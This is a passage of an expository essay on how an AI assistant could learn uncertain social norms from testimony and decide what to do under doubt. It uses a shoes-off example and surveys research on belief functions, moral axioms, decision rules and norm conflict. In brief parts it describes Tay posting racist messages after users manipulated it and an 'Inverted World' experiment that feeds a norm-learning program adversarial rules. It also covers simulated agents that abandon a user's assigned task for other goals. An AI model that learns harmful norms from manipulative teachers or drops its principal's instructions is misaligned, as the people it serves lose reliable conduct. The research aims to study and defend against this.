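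The example shows what the agent loses without a prior. Suppose a speaker who is not being reliable would have said the same words whatever the rule was. Karli was then certain to make her statement if shoes are not required, and had a 0.1 chance of making it if they are, so her statement multiplies the odds of "not required" by 10. Demarcus was certain to yell if shoes are required, and had a 0.7 chance of yelling if they are not, so his yelling multiplies those odds by 0.7, and the two statements together multiply them by 7.

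| Prior probability that shoes are not required | Probability after both statements |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (three answers equally likely) | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 |

The last row might describe a traveller who knows that nine societies in ten require shoes in public. After hearing the same testimony, the traveller should end up at 0.44, far below Olson's interval of [0.863, 0.959]. The interval describes what the two statements support when the agent knows nothing else, so a reasonable agent with background knowledge can hold a belief outside it. An agent that has read about human customs usually has such knowledge.

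The two methods are compatible, however, because an agent can treat the traveller's background knowledge as a third source, with a mass of 0.9 on "required" and 0.1 on "not required". Dempster's rule then also gives 0.44. An agent that has a reasonable prior should therefore use it.

### Speakers who drown out the rest

Suppose the visitor trusts Karli completely and puts a mass of 1 on "not required". Every product that would have supported "required" is then zero, so after the agent discards the conflict, "not required" has a mass of 1 again. Demarcus's statement has no effect on the result, and it still would have none if a thousand people agreed with him.

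Olson calls a rule with this fault dictatorial and fixes it by making the agent keep a little doubt about every speaker. If a statement assigns no mass to the whole set, the agent moves a small amount there before combining it with other statements.

The repair also deals with a problem that Lotfi Zadeh found in Dempster's rule. Suppose one guidebook assigns 0.99 to "required" and 0.01 to "optional", while another assigns 0.99 to "forbidden" and 0.01 to "optional". Only "optional" has support from both, so the rule makes it certain, even though each book gives it just 0.01. If the agent first sets aside 0.1 for doubt about each book, "required" and "forbidden" get 0.47 each and "optional" gets 0.01.

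However, the repair guarantees only that a speaker's evidence never falls to exactly zero. If the agent reserves a doubt of 0.001 about Karli, it would take twenty people as unreliable as Demarcus to outweigh her. The repair also applies only to speakers whom the agent trusts completely. With a reserve of 0.1, a fully trusted speaker's reliability drops to 0.9, while that of a speaker at 0.99 is unchanged, so the second speaker counts for more. Capping every speaker's reliability at the same level would avoid this.

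Letting one person act as dictator, so that their statement alone decides the result, is not always a fault. A host can settle the rule for their own hall, and an assistant would be wrong to keep weighing the host's word against the opinions of guests. Olson, by contrast, aims to learn what a population believes, which no single Flarp can settle.

Speakers can also gain influence by repeating themselves. Olson changes Dempster's rule so that counting the same statement twice has no effect, but a new statement by the same person still counts as new evidence. If Demarcus yelled at ten customers, his statements would together put 0.97 on "required" (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and would outweigh Karli's by nearly four to one. Olson suggests that an agent may need to count only each person's most recent statement.

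Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent, so it overstates belief when speakers copy one another. In an example from Olson and Forbus, a mother, a coach and a janitor all tell a child not to shoot baskets in a closed gym. If each has a reliability of 0.9, the rule gives a belief of 0.999. If the mother was only repeating what the coach had told her, the belief should be 0.99, because only two of the sources are independent. Similarly, three dinner guests who all heard about the shoes from the same host should count as one source.

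### A speaker who changes their mind

Olson requires that the order of the statements make no difference, so a visitor would reach the same conclusion whether they met Demarcus or Karli first. This is sensible when the statements come from two people, but not when one person makes them at different times. If a host said last year that shoes must come off, and says today that guests may keep them on, then under Dempster's rule the old statement would count as much as the new one.

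Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, deal with a single speaker's statements by logic, without any masses. Their examples are about medical privacy, but the rules work equally well for shoes:

- A later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier ban. If a host bans shoes in the house and then says they are fine in the kitchen, guests may wear them in the kitchen.
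- A later ban cancels any earlier permission that it covers. If the host makes the same two statements in the opposite order, guests may not wear shoes anywhere.
- A narrow ban makes an exception to a broad permission, whichever came first. "Shoes are fine" and "no shoes on the white rug" can come in either order.

If the speaker has said nothing relevant, the agent uses a default. Olson and colleagues think it should assume that sensitive acts, such as sharing someone's medical information, are forbidden, and that simple ones, such as sitting down, are permitted.

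An agent following the second rule will sometimes misread people. A host who allowed shoes in the kitchen and later asked people to take them off in the house may have assumed the kitchen exception still applied. But the agent's mistake is a cautious one, and the host can easily correct it.

Olson says in the dissertation that the theory for one speaker and the theory for a population should be combined, but does not yet know how. One possibility is to work out each person's current view first, then combine the views of different people. The second step still needs a suitable rule, and Dempster's rule may be the wrong one.

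### Close votes that look like agreement

When two equally reliable people contradict each other, Dempster's rule represents the disagreement fairly. Olson and Forbus give an example in which both people have a reliability of 0.9. The agent discards the conflict of 0.81 and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.47 on each side and 0.05 unassigned, so neither claim passes the test.

The picture gets worse as more people speak. The table applies the rule to larger groups, again with a reliability of 0.9 for everyone.

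| Say "not required" | Say "required" | Interval for "not required" | Accepted at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | [0.990, 1.000] | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | [0.474, 0.526] | No |
| 2 | 1 | [0.908, 0.917] | Yes |
| 11 | 10 | [0.909, 0.909] | Yes |
| 12 | 10 | [0.990, 0.990] | Yes |

A group that splits 12 to 10 produces the same belief as two people who agree. Its interval is also narrower, because 22 people provide more evidence than two. An agent that saw only the interval would conclude that the Flarps had a clear and well-supported rule.

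This happens because opposing statements cancel out in pairs, leaving only the margin. That is appropriate when the speakers are reporting the same fact. If twelve people remember a library sign saying shoes are optional, and ten remember it saying they are required, at least one side is mistaken, and the larger side is probably right. But Karli and Demarcus are each reporting their own opinion, and both can be telling the truth.

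Olson connects the two questions with the premise that a belief of one member is a belief of the group. Given that premise, two honest Flarps cannot disagree, so the rule has to treat their disagreement as a sign that somebody is unreliable. Olson notices the related problem that the theory attributes the learned belief even to Flarps who have never said anything about shoes. It would be better to drop the premise and conclude, if 22 honest people split 12 to 10, that the Flarps are divided.

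The discarded conflict would be a poor warning for the agent to store, because it is close to 1 when the group splits 12 to 10 but already reaches 0.9 with a single dissenter among 21 people. Estimating the share of people on each side works better. Each person's reliability then affects how much the agent learns about that person's view, and the majority's estimated share stays near 55% however many people speak, as long as they split in the same 12-to-10 ratio.

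### Moral rules that testimony cannot overturn

Even a perfect method of combining statements would show only what a group believes. Olson and Forbus asked how a program that learns norms from people could avoid learning "outdated gender standards". Olson's example of the danger is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter within a day of its release, after it started posting racist and misogynistic messages.

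Olson argues that an agent that learns morality only from other people can at best be right by luck. He uses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his friends tell him, including their joke that the moon is made of cheese. If the moon were made of cheese, Joe's belief would be true, but he wouldn't know it, because he would have believed his friends even if it were false. An agent that has learned "do not hit people" from its teachers is in the same position, because different teachers could have taught it the opposite.

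Joe could check the moon with a telescope, but no sensor can show that hitting is wrong. Olson therefore concludes that an agent has to check a norm against more basic norms, which its designers must build in. The argument assumes, as Olson acknowledges, that some moral claims are objectively true. But someone who doubts this may still want an agent whose conduct does not depend entirely on who happens to teach it.

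The agent first tries to prove from its built-in rules and facts about the world that an act is required or forbidden. If it finds a proof, it adopts that verdict, even if the group disagrees. Otherwise it adopts the group's belief. In both cases it can record what the group believes, which helps it predict what people will do. The agent is therefore completely certain of its built-in rules, unlike the agents that have credences in several moral views.

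To test this, Olson used 109 acts from questionnaires that psychologists had used to study the moral/conventional distinction. The questionnaires labeled 34 of them moral and 75 conventional. Olson taught a program called Companions an "Inverted World" in which every norm was reversed, so that people were supposed to hit one another, eat with their fingers and talk back to their teachers. One version of the program had seven built-in rules. Six forbade harming people, restricting their freedom, treating them unfairly, withholding resources they needed, lying and breaking agreements. The seventh required helping others.

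| | Moral items judged correctly, out of 34 | Inverted conventions learned, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Without built-in rules | 0 | 75 |
| With seven built-in rules | 28 | 74 |

The program also gave a suitable reason for 26 of its 28 correct moral judgments. In one of the other two, it classified coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than a restriction of freedom. Olson and Forbus (2023) had obtained the same scores with five rules in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, before Olson added the rules against lying and breaking agreements.

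The results show that the filter can block bad rules without blocking harmless ones, but the test was fairly easy. The questions used the same logical descriptions of the acts as the training statements, so the program only had to store and retrieve the conventions. Where the original studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson changed the label to fit the built-in rules. Olson also added 120 facts and 20 rules of inference to the program's background knowledge, including one that classes banishing someone because of a disability as discrimination. A program might do much worse on an act its designers had not prepared it for. The statements within each world also did not contradict one another, so the experiment hardly tested Dempster's rule.

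### Why the duty to help failed

The program got six moral items wrong, all of which depended on the duty to help. It blocked all 27 inverted items that broke one of the prohibitions, but only one of the seven that depended on this duty. For example, it could not reject the statement that one should not help an injured person.

The cause is a principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If doing one thing always involves doing another, then the second is required whenever the first is, and the first is forbidden whenever the second is. Hitting someone always involves harming them, so a ban on harm also bans hitting. A general prohibition therefore covers many specific acts.

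A general duty implies almost no specific duties. A duty to help the injured would imply a duty to help, but a duty to help does not imply a duty to help this particular injured person, because one could fulfil it by helping somebody else. From "you must help", the program could infer only vaguer duties, such as a duty to perform some social action.

Olson compares this to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which state exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave people to judge when and how much to do. The logic therefore correctly blocks the inference, but the program lacks the judgment a person would use instead. Olson suggests building in narrower duties, such as one to help anyone who is unconscious, or having the program work out what would happen if nobody helped. If leaving an injured person on the street causes harm, the prohibition on harm might apply.

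This weakness matters for everyday conduct because much of politeness is doing things for people. An assistant with these seven rules would refuse to learn that guests should trip one another at the door, but it would accept that nobody should help a guest who has fallen.

### Who writes the rules and the facts

Olson recognises that built-in rules also come from people, who could be as mistaken as the Flarps. Olson replies that a few very abstract rules depend less on one society's outlook than thousands of specific labels do, and that people should write these rules from behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know their own place in society. Olson doubts that this fully answers the objection.

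Abstract rules can still conflict with manners. The rule against lying applies in every context, so if the program's background knowledge counted praising an overcooked dinner as a lie, the program would reject any custom of doing so. In Olson's more serious example, the ban on harm would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. Olson suggests that the rules might be better used to supply reasons for and against an act, leaving the final judgment to a person.

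The filter can also miss an unjust rule. In a separate run, Olson taught the program the original labels, which included the rules that women should not work as mechanical engineers and that men should not work as nurses. The program accepted all 109 labels, with or without its built-in rules, and each answer counted as correct in the experiment. A woman who works as an engineer harms nobody and treats nobody unfairly, so the program reached no moral verdict on her conduct and adopted the group's ban.

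The ban itself is unfair, but the program never examined it. The program would make the same mistake in the household where only the hired help must go barefoot, since going barefoot breaks none of the seven rules. To catch such cases, an agent would have to check whether imposing a rule is fair, as well as whether following it is wrong.

The facts that connect acts to the rules matter as much as the rules. Some Brahmans believe that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their system to deny that it is morally wrong, though the system could still learn the prohibition as a convention. As with the widow who eats fish, the dispute is about whether the meal causes harm, and the system's designers have decided that it does not.

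Something similar happened with the one inverted convention that the program failed to learn, that pupils should talk back to their teachers. The program's background knowledge connected talking back with harm, so it concluded that talking back was forbidden. Olson counts this as an error because the rule was labelled a convention in the questionnaire. On Buss's view of manners, the program may have been right, since a pupil who is openly rude to a teacher fails to treat the teacher with respect.

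But if rudeness counts as harm, the filter will reject any custom that its designers consider rude. It could also reject slurping soup straight from the bowl, which Olson wanted the program to accept in the Inverted World. A society that saw arguing with a teacher as a sign of attention could not teach the program its custom. None of the seven rules mentions teachers, so anyone who wanted to know why the program refused would have to search nearly a million stored facts for the reason.

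## What should an agent do while the rule is still in doubt?

A probability or an interval describes the evidence for a rule. To turn it into advice, the assistant also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that keeping shoes on costs 10 if the household has a shoes-off rule and nothing if it doesn't. Taking them off costs nothing if there is a rule and 2 if there isn't, because the guest gets cold feet for no reason. Asking the host costs 1 either way, for the interruption, and brings a reliable answer. (These figures are invented and count the costs to guest and host together.)

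If *p* is the probability that the rule holds, the expected costs are:

- shoes on: 10*p*
- shoes off: 2(1 − *p*)
- asking: 1

The guest should keep his shoes on if *p* is below 0.1, ask if it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and take them off if it is above 0.5. The method is the same as for expected choice-worthiness, except that the guest is unsure about a fact rather than about which moral view is right.

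When *p* is 0.2, the household probably has no rule, but keeping shoes on still has an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from asking. If the host is upstairs and can't answer, the guest should take his shoes off whenever *p* is above 1/6. A fixed threshold, such as Oldenburg and Tan's 0.95, ignores these losses. A guest following it would keep his shoes on when *p* is 0.90, for an expected loss of 9, although taking them off would reduce it to 0.2.

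When the agent's credence is close to a boundary, the choice between actions makes little difference. After the guest saw the row of shoes, the assistant's credence was 0.46. At that credence, the expected loss is 1 for asking and 1.08 for taking shoes off.

### Choosing with an interval

Suppose the evidence assigns 0.3 of the mass to the rule and 0.1 against it, and leaves 0.6 unassigned, which gives the rule an interval of [0.3, 0.9]. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, explains that the ends of this interval are the lowest and highest probabilities an agent could reach by dividing up the unassigned mass. The agent can therefore work out which action is best at each probability in the interval, but it needs a way to choose when the best action is not the same for all of them.

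| Decision rule | Shoes on | Ask | Shoes off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at the midpoint, 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | Shoes off |
| Highest expected cost in the interval | 9 | 1 | 1.4 | Ask |
| Lowest expected cost in the interval | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | Shoes off |
| Largest regret in the interval | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Shoes off |
| Best for some value in the interval? | No | Yes | Yes | Ask or shoes off |

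The midpoint comes from dividing the unassigned mass equally between the two answers. *A Distance-Based Decision in the Credal Level* (2015) gives the general formula, which divides the mass on every set equally among its members. With more than two answers, the result depends on how finely the agent divides them. In an earlier example, the assistant assigned a mass of 0.3 to "required", 0.5 to "required or optional" and 0.2 to the whole set. The formula gives "required" a probability of 0.62, so the guest should take off his shoes. If the assistant distinguished three kinds of "optional", with the same evidence about the house, the probability would drop to 0.47 and the guest should ask.

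Picking another number from the interval is no better. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes six bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet is best below 40%, another between 40% and 67%, and a third above that, so an arbitrary choice of probability determines which bet to take.

An agent that minimises the worst expected cost doesn't have to pick a single probability, but it can be too cautious. In Troffaes's example, the corresponding rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, yet at every probability from 28% to 70%, one of the other bets has a higher expected payoff. The same can happen at the door. Suppose asking costs 1.8 and the probability interval is [0.05, 0.9]. The worst expected cost is 9 for shoes on, 1.9 for shoes off and 1.8 for asking, so under this rule the guest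 should ask. But whatever the probability, one of the other two options has an expected cost of at most 1.67. The rule still favours asking because it uses a probability of 0.9 to evaluate shoes on and 0.05 to evaluate shoes off, although the same house can't have both probabilities.

An agent that judges by the worst case may also be better off without information. Suppose half the houses in a street have a shoes-off rule, so the assistant starts at exactly 0.5. A neighbour either always tells the truth about this house or always lies, and the assistant has no idea which. If the neighbour says there is a rule, the probability of a rule equals the probability that the neighbour is truthful, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the neighbour says there is no rule. If the guest cannot ask the host, taking off his shoes is the most cautious choice with or without the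 neighbour's answer, but either answer raises its worst expected loss from 1 to 2. The agent would therefore rather not hear the neighbour. Philosophers call this widening of the probability range "dilation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it partly undermines a result by the statistician I. J. Good that new information has positive expected value.

The same entry describes a problem called belief inertia. If an agent starts with the interval [0, 1] and updates every probability in it by Bayes' theorem, it still has [0, 1] afterwards, whatever it observes. An agent that judges by the worst case would keep asking at every door, even after watching a thousand visitors. Starting with a slightly narrower interval, such as [0.01, 0.99], avoids this.

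A less cautious agent can use the Hurwicz criterion, which gives each option's worst expected loss a weight of α and its best a weight of 1 − α. Taking shoes off then scores 0.2 + 1.2α, so the agent asks only if α is above two thirds. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a choice made in complete ignorance should depend only on each option's best and worst consequences. This result supports the criterion for an agent that knows nothing about a house, but it doesn't determine α.

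Regret is the difference between an option's expected loss and that of the best option at the same probability. The largest regret is 0.4 for taking shoes off and 0.8 for asking, so minimax regret favours taking them off. However, adding an option that the agent then rejects can change this choice. Suppose the guest could also wipe his shoes carefully and keep them on, with a loss of 1.5 if there is a no-shoes rule and none otherwise. The largest regrets are now 0.95 for taking shoes off, 0.8 for asking and 1.15 for wiping, so minimax regret favours asking.

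The last rule in the table, E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best for some value in the interval. It rejects only keeping shoes on, which is best only below 0.1, outside the interval. A similar rule, maximality, rejects an option only if a single alternative beats it at every probability in the interval. The two rules give the same result in the shoe example, but not in Troffaes's example. There, maximality keeps the safe bet because no single bet beats it at every probability, while E-admissibility rejects it.

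Both rules can leave the agent without a decision, which the philosopher Jon Williamson considers a flaw in the whole approach. Its defenders reasonably answer that the evidence may not settle the matter. In that case, an assistant can sometimes give the guest both options and explain their risks, but a robot standing in the doorway still has to do something.

Adam Elga raised another objection, about decisions made in sequence. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias. The first bet it is offered loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. The expected payoff of each could be anything from −10 to 15, so a cautious agent may refuse both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga first argued that no decision rule for intervals could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged that one does. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that a reasonable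 rule may permit it, and that the rule forbidding it has odd implications in other cases. An assistant that knows several related choices are coming can avoid much of the problem by evaluating them together.

The rules disagree only when the interval contains a boundary between two choices. When the interval is [0.6, 0.9], every rule in the table recommends taking shoes off. When the interval shrinks to a single probability, the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility all agree with expected utility (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*).

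### When asking is worth the trouble

If asking carries a loss of *c*, it is the best option when the probability that the rule holds is between *c*/10 and 1 − *c*/2. When *c* is 1.5, that range is only 0.15 to 0.25, and when *c* is above about 1.67, asking is never best. For a guest who will visit five times and cannot find out any other way, one question with a loss of 1 replaces five guesses, so asking is best when the probability is between 0.02 and 0.9.

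A polite host may not give a reliable answer. Suppose that 30% of hosts with a shoes-off rule would still reply "whatever you like", and that the guest then keeps his shoes on. Asking then has an expected cost of 1 + 3*p*, and it is the best choice only when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.2. The wording of the question probably matters, because a host can state the rule by agreeing to "Would you like us to take our shoes off?" but has to refuse a guest who asks "Is it all right if I keep mine on?"

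Much of the burden of asking falls on the host, which an assistant that works for the guest may overlook. If thirty guests' assistants each message the host on the afternoon of a party, the host has to answer the same question thirty times while cooking. One answer that all the assistants can see would be far less trouble. Ayub and Wagner limited their robot to three questions per room for a similar reason. Some questions are also rude. Asking a bereaved family what to wear to the funeral gives them one more thing to deal with, and asking a host in front of other guests whether the food is safe suggests that it might not be.

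A question can also imply that the agent is willing to do something wrong. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe a robot that is told to punch "the student". If the robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, it seems willing to punch at least one of them, even if it refuses after hearing the answer. In earlier studies, people who saw an exchange like this believed more strongly that the robot would consider the act permissible, and they considered it more permissible themselves. An assistant would make the same mistake if a guest told it to post a photo of the host's untidy bedroom and it asked which photo.

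Jackson and Williams's robot first simulates each possible meaning of the request. If several are acceptable, it asks only about those. If only one is acceptable, the robot says it is assuming that meaning and goes ahead. If none is, it explains why it can't comply. An experiment with human participants indicated that this reduced both problems. But the robot must already know which acts are forbidden. A robot that doesn't know whether guests may photograph the house has to ask that before asking which room to photograph.

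### Acting without asking

A guest can copy another visitor without imposing on the host. By the figures in the section on learning rules, 90% of visitors take off their shoes if there is a rule and 30% do if there isn't. A guest who copies one visitor therefore breaks the rule 10% of the time if it exists, and takes off his shoes needlessly 30% of the time if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the rule exists, the expected loss from copying is 0.6 + 0.4*p*, which is never more than the loss from asking. Copying is the best option when *p* is between about 0.06 and 0.58.

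That result depends on the other visitor knowing the rule. If visitors follow it 70% of the time, copying beats asking only when *p* is below 1/6. The other person may also be a resident or a plumber, to whom the rule for guests doesn't apply.

Sometimes one act satisfies every rule that might apply. A guest who brings clean slippers complies whether the household objects to outdoor shoes or to bare feet. If the inconvenience of carrying them is set at 0.5, bringing slippers is better than asking at any probability, and it is the best option when the probability is between 0.05 and 0.75. No single act can satisfy rules that contradict each other. In Buss's example, hosts could show respect by leaving the house before their guests in one country and after them in another.

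The losses from obeying every candidate rule also add up when there are many. Suppose each of the 68 rules that Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer considered kept its starting probability of 0.05 and carried the same losses as in the shoes example. The expected loss would be 129 for obeying them all and 34 for ignoring them all.

A guest can also act in a way that is easy to undo and apologise if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose he pauses on the doormat with his shoes on. If the host has a rule and objects at once, he can apologise and take his shoes off, which reduces the loss from 10 to 1.5. If 80% of hosts with a rule would object, the expected loss is 3.2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the host has a rule, and pausing is better than asking when *p* is below about 0.31. If only 10% would object, pausing is better only when *p* is below about 0.11, because most hosts with a rule would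 say nothing and remain annoyed.

It may therefore be better to choose the action that people can most easily correct if it turns out to be wrong. If a guest takes their shoes off, a host who doesn't mind shoes can cheerfully tell them to put them back on, but if the guest keeps them on, a host who does mind has to criticise them. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as telling an offensive joke, because everyone has already heard it by the time the guest apologises.

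### When known rules conflict

Sometimes an agent is in doubt about what to do because known rules conflict, as with the guest's torn socks. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) presents an early method for such conflicts. Each norm has a weight and a formula in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always" and "until". The agent may suspend a norm at any time step, but each time it does, it receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. It plans to minimize its expected total penalty, counting later penalties slightly less than earlier ones.

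They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, a puddle that could damage the robot would dry up in three steps. The penalty was 2.97 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waited. In another, there was broken glass on the floor, and the robot could not warn the person in the next room, who had a one in eight chance of walking in at each step. This made the penalty for ignoring the glass even once at least 5,001, so the robot vacuumed up the glass and damaged itself.

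In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person, who was on the phone. Interrupting the call had an expected penalty of 3.96, plus 100 because the robot would then leave the glass on the floor permanently. The total of 103.96 was still lower than 200, so the robot interrupted.

The interruption seems right, but the comparison depends heavily on how much the robot discounts the future. Each time step counted for 99% of the one before. If it had counted for 99.5%, the penalty for leaving the floor dirty would have been 200 instead of 100, and by the same arithmetic the robot would have damaged itself instead of interrupting a phone call. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable, and that computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. They also had to supply the norms and weights in advance. An agent in doubt about a norm could multiply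 the norm's weight by the probability that the norm holds, as in the shoes calculation, but they did not try this.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, studied conflicts between a user's instructions, a norm and the chance to do some good. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid with five victims, one of whom the user had told it to save before a deadline. The norm was to stay out of hazardous areas. The researchers compared five designs in 1,000 random scenarios:

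- The amoral agent only followed the user's instructions.
- The utilitarian agent also stopped for other victims when this seemed to improve the outcome.
- The deontic agent followed the instructions but avoided hazards.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent avoided hazards and stopped for others.
- The dutiful agent did the same, but stopped only if it could still save the assigned victim in time.

When crossing hazards took extra time, the dutiful agent saved the most people on average. It and the deontic agent each saved the assigned victim in 81% of scenarios, compared with 73% for the amoral agent, which lost time in the hazards. In a second set of runs, where crossing hazards took no extra time, the dutiful agent still saved the assigned victim in 81% of scenarios. The utilitarian-deontic agent did so in only 51%, because it repeatedly abandoned that victim for others.

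The check that separates these two designs would suit an assistant too. If a guest has promised to be at dinner by eight, the assistant could suggest that he help a neighbour on the way only if he would still arrive on time. The second set of runs also shows how treating a norm as absolute can prevent a rescue. The amoral agent now saved the assigned victim every time. The deontic agent, which differed only in avoiding hazards, failed in 19% of scenarios, although crossing a hazard would have done no harm in the simulation except to break the norm. The utilitarian agent could accept exposure to a hazard if a rescue outweighed it, but the three agents that followed the norm never entered one. None of the five agents had to act under uncertainty about what the norm was.

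### Penalising doubt

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose to make an agent more cautious by adding a penalty for uncertainty. Their system is a filter that takes the action an agent has planned and changes it as little as possible while reducing a penalty for breaking norms. To handle doubt, they add

ρ × (1 − the probability of the most likely classification)

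where the classifications are, for example, "admissible" and "inadmissible", and ρ determines how much the agent dislikes uncertainty. An act therefore has no penalty only if the agent is certain that it is admissible.

In the shoes example, the extra term helps when the agent's best guess is that there is no rule but it still has some doubt. Suppose the agent penalises keeping shoes on by 10 if its best guess is that there is a rule and by 0 otherwise, and ρ is 10. If the probability of a rule is 0.3, the agent's best guess is that there is none, but the extra term adds a penalty of 10 × 0.3 = 3, which equals the expected penalty. Without that term, the penalty for keeping shoes on would be 0.

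Once the chance of a breach passes 0.5, the formula makes keeping shoes on more acceptable as the agent becomes surer that it is forbidden. At 0.6, the penalty is 10 for the likely breach plus 4 for the doubt, or 14. At 0.95, it is only 10.5. This happens because the penalty for doubt shrinks as the agent becomes surer, whether it is surer that the act is wrong or that it is fine. An agent that already used expected penalties would also count the same doubt twice, because it would multiply the chance of a breach by 10 and then add a penalty for the doubt.

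Batzorig and colleagues have not tested this part of their proposal. They simulated a simple control system and a group of four agents moving around a shared space. In the group, their full method reduced near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. None of the simulations varied the penalty for uncertainty or involved everyday norms.

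### Learning from a moral adviser

Another approach is to let people correct the agent's reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024) describes a reinforcement learning agent and a "moral judge" that tells it what it should have done and why. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to almost any kind of AI agent. In GRACE, a moral module determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses the most useful action among them, and a guard blocks any action that doesn't fit a permitted type.

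Their example is a hypothetical therapy chatbot that starts with rules to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the moral module applies the privacy rule, and the chatbot does nothing. A human adviser then objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above every rule that applied in the case, here the privacy rule.

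A host could correct an assistant in the same way. Suppose the assistant tells a guest with an ankle brace to take off his shoes, and the host says he should have kept them on because of the brace. The assistant would learn an exception and the reason for it, so it could explain its advice to the next guest. But it would also give the brace priority over the shoes-off rule everywhere, even on a white rug, because one correction doesn't show how far the exception extends.

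In the paper's next, harder case, the patient also asks the agent not to intervene, and the adviser has never ranked the patient's wishes against the duty to report harm. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the decision-making module chooses between them. That module may consider how real the danger is, but also which action better serves its own task. So when the moral rules don't settle a question, the agent's other goals can determine what it does. An assistant designed to please guests would tend to resolve its remaining doubts about etiquette in the guest's favour.

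GRACE does not assign credences to its rules. The adviser has the final say, so one mistaken correction can change a rule, and the change lasts until somebody notices. The researchers mention two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They have not yet evaluated the full system, including how well it learns from real human advisers.

### What to assume about an unknown act

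An agent also needs a policy for acts that aren't covered by any rule it knows. Jackson and Williams's robot treats an act as permissible unless it is defined as forbidden. GRACE comes closer to the opposite default, because its guard blocks anything that doesn't fit a permitted type. The guard is less strict when the types are broad. For example, the type "protect the patient's location" permits silence and any message that doesn't reveal the location.

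In the shoes example, a wrongful act does 10 units of harm and needless restraint does 2. With those numbers, an agent that cannot ask should refrain by default when more than one in six of the acts it is unsure about are forbidden. If a wrongful act would do 100 units of harm, as it might with someone's medical records, the agent should refrain when more than about one in fifty are forbidden. This supports Olson and colleagues' suggestion that an agent should assume sensitive acts are forbidden and simple ones permitted.

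An agent should also consider how common an action is in the setting. Sarathy and colleagues' participants rejected a scene's usual actions 3% of the time and actions from other scenes 34% of the time. If the limit is a one in six chance of rejection, an agent should allow itself the usual actions and avoid those from other scenes. A single default of allowing or avoiding everything would be wrong for one of the two groups.

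The defaults also differ in what the agent can learn. An agent that does things without knowing whether they are allowed will discover a rule when it breaks one and somebody objects, but an agent that avoids them may never find out that they were allowed.

Neither default helps with duties. Not acting is safe only when the agent has no duty to act. The chatbot that protected a patient's location by doing nothing was following its rules, but a guest who avoids every act that might be forbidden may fail to greet the host.

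## How much do people disagree about everyday conduct, and do language models know it?

A guest deciding whether to ask about shoes, copy another guest or just take his own off needs a starting probability that the house has a rule. Polls cover few rules, so Oldenburg and Tan suggested taking that probability from a language model. How well this works depends on how widely people disagree and whether the model's estimates reflect that disagreement.

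### What ninety societies have in common

The broadest evidence about people comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do 15 ordinary things, such as eating, crying or arguing, in 10 situations, such as on a bus, in a library or at a funeral. The six-step scale was coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the 150 combinations, so a society's average for one combination rests on about 54 ratings.

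People in different societies ranked combinations of behaviour and situation in much the same order of appropriateness. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, so a traveller wondering whether to sing in a foreign library can usually rely on what she learned at home.

People also agreed about what is wrong with an act. Participants said whether someone who disapproved would find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. They tended to choose "vulgar" for kissing in a job interview, "inconsiderate" for laughing out loud in a library and "lacks sense" for reading a newspaper at the movies. The researchers split the societies into halves by moral outlook and compared how often people in each half chose each objection for each act in each situation. The halves' answers correlated at 0.88 or more for all three objections. Whether people called an act vulgar depended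 almost entirely on the act, while the other two objections depended mostly on the situation. An agent that learns of a rule against cursing in restaurants can therefore be fairly confident that people also dislike cursing in parks, but it should not extend a library's rule against laughing to other places.

### Moral priorities and twenty years of change

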